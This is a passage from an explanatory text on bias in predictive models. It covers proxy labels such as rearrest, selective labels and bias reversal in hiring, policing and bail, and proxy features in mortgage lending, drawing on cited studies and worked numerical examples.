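| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% | 6 points |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% | 6 points |

Within states, the police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape. For robbery and assault, they arrested white offenders at a higher rate than Black offenders, contrary to the common claim.

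Most of the difference depends on where the offence took place. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Each city's police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of the Tennessee assaults with a Black offender and 5% of those with a white offender, so its low arrest rate lowered the state's arrest rate for Black offenders much more than its rate for white offenders. Detroit had the same effect in Michigan.

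Fogliato and colleagues offer several possible explanations: police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, residents who distrust the police may cooperate less, and departments may record crimes differently. They tried to isolate the role of race by adjusting for the circumstances of each crime, but the remaining association changed in size and even direction depending on which crimes they included, so they drew no conclusion about cause.

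The data leave out drug offences and crimes that nobody reported. In 2019, victims reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police. The data also count most Hispanic people as white, and police probably arrested the wrong person in some cases. The data cover 16 states, but not Florida, so they can't settle the dispute about Broward County.

Still, they are strong evidence that arrest records are not uniformly biased against Black people. Rearrest probably overstates their relative risk for drug offences and, at least in these states, understates it for robbery and assault. A model that predicts rearrest for any offence combines these errors, and which error is larger will vary from place to place.

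Other errors depend more on the offence than on race. Only about a quarter of reported rapes led to an arrest, so a model trained on rearrest may understate the risk from sex offenders compared with people who commit assaults. Arrests also distort features, because a defendant's past arrests are an incomplete list of past crimes, and the gaps depend on where the person lived and what they did. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) calls error in the features "measurement bias", as distinct from label bias. Its example is judging job stability by days worked in the past three years, which counts against women who took maternity leave.

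### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that adding a feature to a model can do harm when the label is a proxy. Developers often include every feature they have because they expect useful ones to help and useless ones to do no harm. Under the paper's rule, a developer should leave a feature out if, among people who are alike on the model's other features, it is positively correlated with the label and negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the reverse.

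The main example is the neighbourhood where someone lives. Suppose people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an average of four offences a year. Carl lives in the heavily policed one, where half of all offences lead to an arrest. Neil lives in the other, where a quarter do. Each man had two arrests last year, which suggests that Carl committed about four offences and Neil about eight. Suppose also that people's behaviour moves halfway back towards the average each year. Carl will then commit four offences next year and Neil six. On average, the police will arrest Carl twice and Neil 1.5 times.

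Among people with the same arrest record, those who live in the heavily policed neighbourhood therefore tend to have more future arrests but commit fewer future crimes. A model that includes neighbourhood will correctly predict more arrests for Carl than for Neil, and a court that reads its score as a risk of crime will wrongly treat Carl as the more dangerous man. A model that uses only past arrests will give the two men the same score, which still understates Neil's risk relative to Carl's, but by less.

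The proof is short. Write Y for the true outcome, Z for the feature in question and X for the other features. Let D be the amount by which adding Z changes the model's prediction. Adding Z then changes the mean squared error in predicting Y by

E[D²] − 2E[Cov(D, Y | X)]

where E is an average over everyone and Cov(D, Y | X) measures whether D and Y rise together among people with the same X. The first term can't be negative. If the prediction is linear in Z, D rises or falls with Z according to Z's correlation with the label. When Z's correlation with Y has the opposite sign, the covariance is negative, and subtracting it increases the error further. Adding Z also increases the error if it has no correlation with Y at all, because the first term remains. For models that aren't linear in Z, the opposite signs alone don't guarantee the result, and a developer would need to know how the whole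 prediction varies with Y.

The rule is hard to apply because it requires a correlation with an outcome that nobody has observed. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrated this with 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large US county. They trained one model on age and past arrests and another that also used location, then simulated true offending under different assumptions. Leaving out location helped if people from heavily policed districts offended less than others with the same age and arrest record, but hurt if they offended sufficiently more. The arrest records were compatible with either assumption.

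The researchers tested the idea more directly on a synthetic version of the health data from Obermeyer and colleagues, which included illness as well as cost. They trained two models to predict cost. One used all 150 features, and the other left out demographic features and past costs. The second model found more patients with serious needs, however many places were available, and enrolled more Black patients.

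The rule won't always lower scores for the group people expect it to help. Suppose residents of Memphis and Nashville were equally prone to assault. Among people with the same arrest record, those living in Memphis would have fewer rearrests but commit more assaults, because the Memphis police make fewer arrests. Leaving out the city would therefore raise scores in Memphis, where 89% of the recorded offenders were Black.

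### Modelling the error

Dropping a feature also discards any information it could have provided about the label's error. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) shows that a developer who knows enough about how the label arises can do better by modelling that process. The method treats the true outcome as an unknown quantity and specifies how that outcome produces the label.

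In the example of groups A and B, a developer who knows that the police catch 50% of offenders in group A and 25% in group B can divide 10% by 0.5 and 5% by 0.25 to recover the true rate of 20% in both. But a developer who believes that the police catch only 20% of offenders in group B will estimate a rate of 25% for that group and create a new bias against it.

Mikhaeil and colleagues apply their method to diabetes, where the label is a diagnosis. They assume that people without health insurance need more severe symptoms before a doctor diagnoses them, and use research on the prevalence of diabetes to set the size of the difference. Their model's predictions were more accurate and more equitable than those of a model trained directly on diagnoses. When outside knowledge is weak, they recommend trying a range of assumptions to see how much the predictions change. *From Ground Truth to Measurement*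 (2026) takes a similar approach to labels that people assign by judgement. It treats each label as a mixture of the quality being judged and influences on the person judging it. A manager's rating of an employee's potential would fit that description.

Coston proposes a test that doesn't require an estimate of the true outcome. It compares how well a model's scores predict acceptable outcomes, such as grades, with how well they predict something the model should not predict, such as race. The tester first recalibrates the scores separately for each outcome to make the comparison fair, then checks whether the errors are reliably larger for race than for grades.

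Coston tried this on a model that used test scores and college grades to predict law students' first-year grades. The model passed for gender but not for race. Its predictions correlated more strongly with being white (0.39) than with the grades it was supposed to predict (0.22). A version trained to conceal race also failed. Failing is inconclusive because the sample may be too small, and 93% of the students in these data were white. A model could also pass by predicting rearrest far better than it predicts race, yet still overstate one group's risk because the police watched that group more closely.

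## Records shaped by who was chosen before

Training data can have missing labels as well as wrong ones. A court learns whether defendants return for trial only if a judge releases them. If prejudice influenced those release decisions, it also influenced which outcomes are available to train the next model.

Past prejudice against a group makes some models biased against that group, a pattern often summed up as "bias in, bias out". In others, more past prejudice leads to a model that is more favorable to the group.

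### Copying decisions and predicting outcomes

A firm with ten years of hiring records could use its past hiring decisions as labels and train a model to copy its recruiters. Every past applicant has such a label. The firm could instead use a later outcome, such as whether a new employee did well in the first year, but it has that label only for the people it hired. Researchers call this selective labels.

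Users of a model want to know P(Y = 1 | X), the chance of an outcome Y for a person with features X. As De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, records with selective labels supply P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance for a person with those features whom an earlier decision-maker selected (D = 1). A model trained on these records estimates the second probability, which its users may mistake for the first. The two are equal only if people who were not selected would have had the outcome as often as selected people with the same features.

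Some developers combine the approaches by keeping every applicant in the sample and counting anyone the firm didn't interview or hire as a failure. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) describes both this method and copying recruiters' decisions as common in hiring software.

### Amazon's résumé tool

The best-known hiring model that disfavoured women was an experimental tool at Amazon. Most of what the public knows about it comes from a Reuters article, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relied on five anonymous sources. A team in Edinburgh began work in 2014 and built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, using about 50,000 terms from résumés Amazon had received over ten years. The tool gave candidates one to five stars.

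By 2015 Amazon had realized that the ratings for software developers and other technical posts weren't neutral between men and women. The models gave lower ratings to résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to graduates of two women's colleges. They gave higher ratings to résumés with verbs more common among male engineers, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon removed the effect of the terms it had found, but couldn't be sure that the models wouldn't disadvantage women in other ways. The tool also often recommended unqualified people, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but didn't dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

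Dastin does not report what the models were trained to predict, how large the penalties were, or how many women the tool recommended. He attributes the bias to the fact that most of the résumés came from men, but that wouldn't be enough to explain it if the models were trained to predict who was hired. If recruiters had accepted equal shares of similar men and women, the word "women's" wouldn't have predicted who was hired, however rarely it appeared. The models could have learned the penalty if recruiters had accepted a smaller share of women, or if the developers had designed the models to favor résumés like those of a mostly male group. The case is therefore a plausible example of a model copying past decisions, but nobody outside Amazon can confirm it.

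### What a court or bank never observes

Pretrial release is the standard example of selective labels. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date. A model that predicts missed court dates therefore learns only from people whom judges thought safe enough to release. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that over 60% of Americans live in places where courts use risk assessment tools.

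Lenders don't learn whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid, which makes it hard even to measure whether their lending is fair. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups would repay, and a bank approves 90 of them in group A and 50 in group B. A measure called equality of opportunity compares how often people who would repay get a loan, and here the rates are 90% and 50%. But the bank knows who repaid only among its borrowers, all of whom it approved, so its records show both rates as 100%. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that this measure always shows a gap of zero among accepted people, and that two other common measures can also show no gap when there is one in the whole population.

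### A prejudiced manager and three models

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply to a firm. In each group, 50 people interview well, and 80% of them would succeed in the job. The other 50 interview badly, and 40% of them would succeed. Each group therefore has 60 people who would succeed. The manager hires everyone from group A but, out of prejudice, hires only the 50 people in group B who interviewed well. Nobody records how the interviews went, so a model can use only an applicant's group.

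| What the model predicts | Training sample | Score for A | Score for B | Score for B if the manager had hired everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in the job | People hired | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Being hired | All applicants | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Success, counting everyone not hired as a failure | All applicants | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The model that predicts success gives group B the higher score, because 80% of the people hired from that group succeeded (40 of 50), compared with 60% of those hired from group A (60 of 100). The manager held group B to a higher standard, so the people hired from it were more likely to succeed. This is bias reversal, in which more bias against a group in past decisions raises the score the model gives that group. When the model predicts either of the other two labels, the manager's prejudice lowers group B's score, which is bias inheritance.

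The favourable score of 0.8 is also wrong, because only 60% of group B would succeed if the firm hired all of them. Bias reversal also does not guarantee that the disfavoured group ends up ahead. Suppose people in group B succeeded 55% of the time if they interviewed well and 35% if they interviewed badly. The manager's prejudice would raise the group's score from 0.45 to 0.55, which is still below group A's 0.6.

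### The general result

Rambachan and Roth (2020) proved the general version in *Bias In, Bias Out? Evaluating the Folk Wisdom*, using police searches as their main example. Let Y be 1 if a pedestrian is carrying contraband and 0 if not. The police record some features X, such as age and location. The officer also sees something that never reaches the records, U, such as how the person behaves. R is 1 for a Black pedestrian and 0 for a white one. An officer searches, written S = 1, when

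E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c − τR

where the left side is the estimated chance of finding contraband, c is the cost of a search, and τ measures the officer's prejudice. If c is 0.3 and τ is 0.1, officers search white people whose estimated chance is at least 30% and Black people whose chance is at least 20%.

The three theorems describe what happens to the predictions for Black pedestrians with given features as τ rises:

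1. E[Y | X, R = 1, S = 1], the predicted chance of contraband learned from people whom officers searched, falls or stays the same.
2. E[S | X, R = 1], the predicted chance of a search, rises or stays the same.
3. E[YS | X, R = 1], the predicted chance that an officer searches and finds contraband, rises or stays the same.

To prove the first theorem, let μ be the average risk among Black people with features X, and V the amount by which the officer's private information raises or lowers the estimate for one person. The officer searches when V is at least the threshold c − τ − μ. The average risk among those searched is μ plus their average V. A more prejudiced officer has a lower threshold and so also searches people with lower values of V, which brings the average down. If prejudice led officers to search every Black pedestrian, the sample would be complete and the prediction for them would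 be correct. The other two theorems follow because a lower threshold adds searches without removing any, and an extra search can only add to the contraband found.

In hiring, prejudice raises the threshold instead of lowering it, so a model trained on outcomes among those hired gives the disfavoured group higher scores. High scores help applicants, so the model again becomes more favourable to that group. Rambachan and Roth point out that the result also applies to favouritism. If past decision-makers applied a lower standard to a group as a form of affirmative action, a model trained on the outcomes could rate that group lower.

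Whether an employer profits more from a model that reverses bias or one that inherits it depends on how prejudiced past hiring was. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (Jin, 2022) compares the profits a firm would make from a disadvantaged group's applicants using a model that predicts qualification among past hires, which reverses bias, and one that predicts the hire, which inherits it. Average profits are equal at a single level of past prejudice. Below that level, the firm earns more with the model that reverses bias, and above it, with the model that inherits bias. The manager's example suggests why. If the firm needs a 70% success rate to break even, a score of 0.8 for group B would lead it to hire the whole group at a loss, whereas a score of 0.5 would not.

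### A simulation with New York police records

Rambachan and Roth tested the theorems on records from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, under which police made over 4 million stops and 350,000 searches between 2008 and 2013. They kept only stops of Black and non-Hispanic white people that led to a search, so they knew whether each person had contraband. They treated age, sex, build, time and place as the recorded features, and the officer's stated reason for the stop, such as a suspicious object, as the private information.

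The researchers then estimated each person's risk and hid the results of the lower-risk searches, as though the police had never made them. By using different thresholds for Black and white people, they created data sets with different levels of prejudice. Half of the searches remained in every data set, but the share of Black people among them ranged from 80% to 95%. As prejudice rose, a model trained on the remaining results placed fewer Black people in the riskier half, while models that predicted whether someone would be searched, or would be searched and found with contraband, placed more Black people there.

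The exercise shows that the effects appear with ordinary regression and a finite sample. It's weaker evidence about real policing, because the researchers generated the prejudice with the same kind of rule they assume in their theorems.

### What bias reversal depends on

Bias reversal requires an unbiased label. The police results would be biased if officers planted evidence on Black people or ignored evidence against white people. In the hiring example, if supervisors fail to record more than a quarter of group B's successes, its score falls from 0.8 to below group A's 0.6. The retail managers' ratings of potential are biased, and rearrest can be too.

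The decision-maker must also know something useful that the records omit. If interviews did not predict performance, the 50 people hired from group B would be no better than the 50 rejected. About 60% of those hired would succeed, and the model would score the groups equally. If interviews were useful but the firm recorded how they went, the model would correctly give 0.8 to anyone who interviewed well. But it would have no examples of people from group B who interviewed badly, so it would have to estimate their chances from group A or from the stronger half of group B.

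Rambachan and Roth show that bias reversal still occurs when decision-makers make random mistakes in estimating risk, provided the mistakes are unrelated to a person's true risk and their distribution meets a technical condition. They warn that other kinds of discrimination may have different effects. For example, a manager who finds it harder to judge people from group B might hire half of them more or less at random. Those hired would again have a success rate of about 60%, and bias reversal would disappear even though the manager had turned away 50 people.

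The final condition is that the model can use race, or recover it from proxy features. In the hiring example, a model without information about group membership would predict a 0.67 chance of success for everyone, because 100 of the 150 people hired succeeded. Where features reveal race only partly, the effect can even mostly benefit the other group. Suppose one district has nearly all the white pedestrians and only a few of the Black ones, and prejudice leads officers to search more low-risk Black people there. The predicted risk for the district would fall, and most of the people who benefited would be white.

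Removing race from a model may not help the group that the removal is meant to protect. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of teachers whose recommendation letters underrate pupils of one race. Only a model that uses race can learn that these pupils earn better college grades than their letters suggest.

### Evidence from résumé screening

The theorems compare models trained on more and less prejudiced decisions, but an employer usually chooses between using a model and leaving the decision to its recruiters. A model that inherits some bias may still make better decisions than the people it learned from.

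Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, argues that whether a model trained on past hiring decisions repeats the recruiters' bias depends on how consistent the recruiters were. Suppose a recruiter repeatedly chooses between a candidate from an elite college, who has a 30% chance of passing the interview, and one from an ordinary college, who has a 60% chance. The recruiter is biased towards the elite candidate, but moods and distractions lead them to pick the other one 20% of the time. If everyone not interviewed counts as a failure, ordinary candidates have a recorded success rate of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and elite candidates have 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. A model trained on these records will pick the elite candidate every time and so do worse than the recruiter.

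If the recruiter had picked the ordinary candidate 40% of the time, the recorded rates would be 0.24 and 0.18, and the model would always make the better choice. It does so whenever the recruiter picks that candidate more than a third of the time. Inconsistent recruiters are, in effect, running an accidental experiment. Cowgill also finds that models fit past decisions most closely when they repeat the bias, so a close fit, like the one at St George's, is a poor reason to trust them.

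Cowgill then ran a field experiment at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company trained its model on several hundred thousand past applications, labeled by whether the applicant got a job offer, so applicants who never got an interview counted as failures. The model scored about 40,000 new applicants and estimated that about 800 of them had at least a 10% chance of an offer. A random half of these received an interview automatically, while recruiters screened the other half as usual. Neither the interviewers nor the candidates knew about the experiment.

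Of the candidates whom the model chose but recruiters would have rejected, 37% passed their interviews. These candidates were 14% more likely to pass than those chosen by both, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. The gains came largely from people without referrals, experience or elite degrees, which fits the theory and is relevant to class bias. The paper's introduction also lists women and racial minorities among those who benefited, but this draft's section on differences between candidates is blank, so the paper provides little evidence on race or gender.

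Li and colleagues studied 88,666 applications for consulting, finance and data jobs at a Fortune 500 company between 2016 and 2019. They trained a model to predict whether the firm would hire someone after an interview, using data only from applicants who had been interviewed. Bias reversal can occur in this set-up, but Black and Hispanic applicants made up only 4.2% of the people the model chose for interview, compared with 9.4% of those the recruiters chose. Women made up 41% of the model's choices, up from 34% of the recruiters'. The researchers estimated that the firm would have hired 32% of the people the model chose, compared with 10% of those the recruiters chose.

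These results don't contradict the theorem, because nobody knows how the model would have scored Black and Hispanic applicants if the recruiters had been less prejudiced, or whether they were prejudiced at all. The theorem also requires recruiters to notice useful things that the data omit, and the firm's recruiters seem not to have done so. The firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters granted far more interviews than others. If they had noticed such things, the strict recruiters should have picked stronger candidates than the lenient ones. They didn't, probably because recruiters saw little beyond the standard fields of an online form. The label may have been biased too, since it recorded whom the firm's interviewers chose to hire.

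The researchers also tried a model that deliberately gathers information about unfamiliar applicants. Its score is the estimated chance of a hire plus a bonus for uncertainty:

score = Ê[Y | X] + 1.96 × B(X)

The selection rule adds a bonus, B(X), that is larger for applicants whose features are unusual in the training sample. Under this rule, Black and Hispanic applicants made up 24.3% of those selected, and the estimated hiring rate was 27%. When the model had no access to race, ethnicity or gender, Black and Hispanic applicants still made up 14% of those selected.

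A firm that used the rule would learn about the kinds of applicants its recruiters had rarely interviewed. The bonus shrinks as evidence accumulates, so the gain in diversity would last only if those applicants proved as good as others. Li and colleagues used past records and had to estimate outcomes for applicants who were never interviewed, so a live trial could produce different results.

### Estimating the missing outcomes

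Selective labels may reveal very little without further assumptions. In the hiring example, the firm knows that 40 people from group B succeeded, but not how the 50 it rejected would have done. The group's true success rate could be anything from 40%, if all 50 would have failed, to 90%, if all would have succeeded. The firm therefore can't tell which group has the higher success rate. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies what these incomplete records can still show about the trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

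Giving extra weight to selected people who resemble those who weren't selected can narrow the range. Li and colleagues did this to estimate hiring rates. The method assumes that the recorded features include everything relevant to both the selection and the outcome. A 2020 paper by Coston and colleagues makes the same assumption. Later work by Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy allows limited departures from it and calculates a range of answers.

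Reweighting also requires that similar people had some chance of selection. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that in New Hampshire some defendants arrested for murder are ineligible for release, so there may be no comparable released defendants to reweight. They propose treating experts' decisions as correct wherever experts almost always agree. They tested this on 83,311 reports to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Officials there learn whether a child later goes into care only if they look into the report. The change made little difference to the model's measured accuracy, because staff confidently dismissed few reports.

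The proposal is risky if experts agree because they share a prejudice. The manager in the hiring example always rejected people from group B who interviewed badly. Labelling them all as failures would lower the group's success rate to 40%, as in the last row of the table.

Another option is to fill in the missing labels with predictions. Valdrighi and colleagues derive how far this can mislead someone comparing two groups' success rates. The apparent gap equals the true gap plus

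r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀

where r is the share of a group that the decision-maker rejected and ε is the average error in the predictions for those people. In the hiring example, a model trained on hires would predict a rate of 0.8 for the rejected half of group B, whose true rate is 0.4. That gives r₁ε₁ = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, while r₀ε₀ is zero because the manager rejected nobody from group A. The prediction creates a 20-point gap between two equally good groups. Valdrighi and colleagues propose a method that limits this error by accepting some people partly in order to learn from them. In partly simulated tests, it came close to the results of a method that knew every true label.

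Courts sometimes provide better evidence because they assign judges almost at random. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) uses the nearly random assignment of bail judges in New York City to estimate what would happen if every defendant were released. Suppose three judges release 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants, and that 20%, 22% and 24% of the people they release, respectively, miss court or are arrested again. Because the judges see similar defendants, a researcher can extend the trend and estimate that the figure would be 26% if a judge released everyone. The estimate depends on the trend continuing, but not on the files containing everything the judges saw.

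Arnold and colleagues found that a conventional model, trained only on released defendants, gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than those of white defendants with the same underlying likelihood of misconduct. One source of this gap was the model's features, such as previous felony convictions, which were more common among Black defendants than among comparable white defendants. They removed such differences from each feature and used their estimates for all defendants instead of the outcomes of released ones. This eliminated the gap and reduced the model's mean squared error by 12.1%.

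Their method uses race explicitly, so a court might regard it as unlawful disparate treatment. It also counts rearrest as misconduct, so it corrects for who was in jail but not for whom the police chose to arrest.

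## Features that reveal race, gender or class

Many lenders and employers delete race and gender from their data before they train a model. This rarely removes the information, because other features are correlated with race and gender. The program at St George's inferred race from surname and place of birth. A surname can be a strong clue, but a model with many features can learn as much by combining weak ones.

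### How weak clues add up

Suppose a bank's applicants are split evenly between groups A and B, and their files contain several yes/no features that each predict a person's group correctly 60% of the time. For example, if 60% of group B rent their homes and 60% of group A don't, someone who guesses that renters are in group B and everyone else is in group A will be right 60% of the time.

Suppose each of three features independently indicates the right group with probability 0.6. The best guess is the group that most of them indicate. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the guess is correct about 65% of the time. Accuracy rises to about 73% with ten such features and about 92% with fifty.

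If group B defaults more often for reasons the files don't record, training a model to predict default will give each of the fifty features a small weight. The weighted sum of the features will then act as a rough measure of membership in group B, even though the model has no separate step for guessing the group.

The calculation assumes that the features are independent within each group. Fifty features that all restate a person's postcode reveal no more than one does, and real files fall between these extremes. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2020) tested whether models could identify Black and Hispanic borrowers from ordinary US mortgage data, such as income, credit score, loan size and state. Given one Black or Hispanic borrower and one borrower from another group, the models rated the first as more likely to be Black or Hispanic about 75% of the time,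 compared with 50% by chance. Language models can find further clues in names and dialect.

### What counts as a proxy feature

A proxy feature is a feature or combination of features that carries information about a protected attribute. In symbols, P(G | Z) differs from P(G), where G is the person's group and Z is the feature. The definition doesn't depend on what the developer intended or on whether the feature is useful.

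| Feature | What it reveals | How else it might predict the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode | Race and class, where neighbourhoods are segregated | Local job losses may make default more likely |
| Career gap | Gender, because more women take leave to raise children | Skills may be out of date |
| Women's college | Gender, for those who attended one | The quality of the teaching may affect job performance |
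| Prior arrests | Race, gender and local policing | People who offended before may offend again |
| Income | Race, gender and class | Borrowers with more money can repay more easily |

Average accuracy is a poor test of whether a feature reveals gender. Suppose half of all applicants are women and 1% of those women attended a women's college. Knowing who attended one raises the accuracy of guessing an applicant's gender from 50% to only 50.5%, but it identifies those few applicants as women almost perfectly. A penalty for attending, like the one in Amazon's tool, falls only on women. A career gap, by contrast, slightly changes the odds that an applicant is a woman for many people, but doesn't reveal any one person's gender.

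Income is a proxy for race and gender, but it is also close to a direct measure of class, which a lender can usually consider openly.

All five features meet the definition, as would most facts in a typical file, so the definition can't determine which features to delete. The law uses a narrower definition. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) describe a proxy for race as a characteristic that correlates with race and that the lender can't justify as a business necessity. Income usually wouldn't count as a proxy, because lenders can usually justify using it. Some researchers have instead tried to block every indirect effect of race. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues point out that under one prominent definition of fairness that takes this approach, the only permissible algorithm in many situations makes the same decision for everyone, whatever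 their risk.

### Predicting the group and predicting the outcome

A more useful check is whether a feature still predicts the outcome among people of the same group. For example, a lender might have 1,000 past borrowers in each of two groups, with 80% of group A living in the north of a city and 80% of group B living in the south. The table gives default rates in three possible versions of this city.

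| How postcode relates to default | A, north | A, south | B, north | B, south | Everyone, north | Everyone, south |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only by tracking the group | 6% | 6% | 12% | 12% | 7.2% | 10.8% |
| Only within each group | 6% | 10% | 6% | 10% | 6% | 10% |
| Both | 5% | 7% | 10% | 12% | 6% | 11% |

In the first city, a model that isn't given people's group membership will rate people in the south as riskier, even though where people live makes no difference to risk within either group. It will overstate the risk of the 200 people in group A who live in the south and understate the risk of the 200 people in group B who live in the north. If the lender adds group membership to the model, the weight on postcode falls to zero.

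In the second city, adding group membership to the model changes nothing. Postcode is still a proxy feature by the definition above, and most of group B will still get the higher risk score, but the model isn't using postcode as a substitute for group membership. The same was true of savings at the first bank, where the gap between groups reflected historical bias.

The third city is probably the most realistic. Without access to group membership, the model finds a five-point difference between south and north, although the difference within each group is only two points. The general formula is

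weight without the group = β + γδ

where β is the feature's effect within each group, γ is the difference between groups among people with the same feature, and δ measures how strongly the feature tracks the group. Here β is 2 points, γ is 5 points, and δ is 0.6, because group B makes up 80% of the south and 20% of the north. So 2 + 5 × 0.6 = 5, and three of the five points come from postcode standing in for the group.

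A developer who has recorded each person's group can estimate β separately, then score each district by the average of the two groups' rates, which is 7.5% in the north and 9.5% in the south. The two-point difference reflects the effect of postcode itself, and people in the same district get the same score whatever their group. But these scores are less accurate overall than those of the model trained without group data, and the developer has to collect race or gender data to produce them.

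### Flexible models and mortgage default

A model can also use a feature as a proxy for group membership when the feature's average is the same in both groups. Suppose people in group A have middling incomes, while those in group B mostly have very low or very high ones. A straight line relating income to default can't separate the groups. A more flexible model can predict higher risk at both extremes, and therefore for most of group B. Fuster and colleagues call this "triangulation".

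A more flexible model can change a group's scores even without triangulation, which means inferring group membership from other features. The true relationship between income and default might be a curve that is the same for every group. Replacing a straight-line model with one that fits this curve will change predictions most at incomes where the line and curve are furthest apart, and one group may have more people at those incomes. Fuster and colleagues proved that an optimal flexible model's predictions have the same average as those of a more restricted model but are more spread out, so switching to the flexible model must make some borrowers look riskier and others safer.

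To measure the two effects, they used 9.4 million US mortgages issued between 2009 and 2013. They counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind within three years. They compared logistic regression with a random forest, a flexible model that combines many decision trees. Without race as a feature, the random forest explained about 3.2% of the variation in default and the logistic regression about 2.8%.

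Most of the random forest's advantage over the logistic regression in ranking borrowers by risk came from its flexibility rather than from inferring race. Adding race to the logistic regression closed only about 6% of the gap, but it should have closed most of it if the advantage had come from inferring race. When the researchers switched to the random forest first and then added race, race accounted for about 10% of the total improvement. The result is less firm for precision, the share of predicted defaults that are real. Race accounted for about 6% to 31% of the improvement in precision, depending on the order of the steps and whether race could interact with other features.

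This method divides up the accuracy gain across all borrowers, most of whom were neither Black nor Hispanic. Triangulation could still have a larger effect on the scores of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

The researchers then simulated a competitive market in which lenders set interest rates according to predicted risk. Switching to the random forest raised the acceptance rate from 77.7% to 79.3% for Black applicants and from 90.3% to 91.1% for white applicants, which narrowed the gap slightly. But the difference in average interest rates between Black and white borrowers rose from about 0.11 to 0.15 percentage points, and rates also varied more among Black borrowers. These changes came from predicting risk better, mostly without inferring anyone's race.

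### Refusals and prices in US mortgages

Government-backed mortgage programmes in the United States use automated underwriting software that can't take account of race, neighbourhood or postcode. Bhutta and colleagues studied nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019 that went through this software. Lenders refused 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants. If the lenders had followed the software's recommendations, the gap would still have been about 9 percentage points.

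Black applicants had credit scores about 40 points lower on average and larger debts relative to their incomes. Among applicants with similar recorded risk factors, including these two, the software was 1.5 percentage points less likely to recommend approval for Black applicants than for white ones. The software had no access to applicants' race, so the difference must come from something else in the applications, such as cash reserves.

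Lenders can overrule the software. Bhutta and colleagues found that lenders refused Black applicants 2 percentage points more often than similar white applicants, after adjusting for the software's recommendations and the recorded risk factors. A comparable study of the early 1990s found a gap of about 8 percentage points. Bhutta and colleagues think that even the 2-point gap overstates how much lenders treat similar people differently. The gap was largest at lenders that were also strict with white applicants and close to zero at the most lenient ones. That pattern fits lenders applying a strict rule about something like cash reserves to everyone.

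These findings concern unequal treatment of similar applicants. Bhutta and colleagues did not assess whether every risk factor was justified, and they note that earlier discrimination, for instance by employers, may have lowered some applicants' credit scores.

Researchers disagree more about interest rates. *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) examined loans with government-backed guarantees, on which lenders should bear little risk of default. It found that Black and Latino borrowers paid higher rates than white borrowers of equivalent risk, at a total cost of over $450 million a year. The gap was larger in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. Lenders that relied on financial technology had similar gaps on loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but smaller ones on some other loans. These gaps could arise if lenders charged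 more to people who were less likely to shop around.

The interest rate is only part of a mortgage's price, since borrowers can pay "discount points" up front to lower the rate. *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (Bhutta and Hizmo, 2020) found that differences in points offset the racial gaps in rates. Lenders offered minority and white borrowers the same combinations of rates and points, but minority borrowers tended to choose higher rates and pay less up front, perhaps because they preferred to or had less cash. Using data from 2018 and 2019, Bhutta and colleagues estimated the unexplained gap in rates at 0.01 percentage points for Black borrowers and 0.02 for Hispanic borrowers, or $1 to $2 a month on a $200,000 loan.

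### When race and class stand in for each other

If minority borrowers chose higher rates because they had less cash, some of the extra cost that appears to come from being Black comes from having less money. Black applicants in the mortgage data have lower incomes on average, so race and class each give information about the other. Researchers who record only one of them can attribute the other's effects to it.

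The first bank lent only to people with savings, which 600 of 1,000 people in group A had and 200 of 1,000 in group B. It would refuse 400 people from group A and 800 from group B. A study that recorded only race would correctly show that the bank refused group B twice as often, but not that lack of savings was the reason. It would also reveal little about the refused applicants from group A, who made up a third of the total.

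Suppose another lender ignores savings, approves everyone in group A and refuses half of group B at random. It will approve 700 of the 800 people with savings, or 88%, and 800 of the 1,200 without, or 67%. A study that recorded only savings would report a large class gap, although every refusal was due to race. Someone with data on both race and savings could see that savings made no difference within group B.

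Recording both race and income doesn't settle how to interpret them. Researchers who adjust for income can learn whether a lender treats people with similar incomes alike, but not how much worse Black applicants fare overall. Income is also an incomplete measure of class, since everyone at the first bank had the same income but different savings.

### Judging people by their school's results

Some proxy features are averages over other people. A lender that uses a college's default rate, for example, judges an applicant partly by whether the college's former students repaid their loans. If 15% of those students default, the same rate still applies to the 85% who don't.

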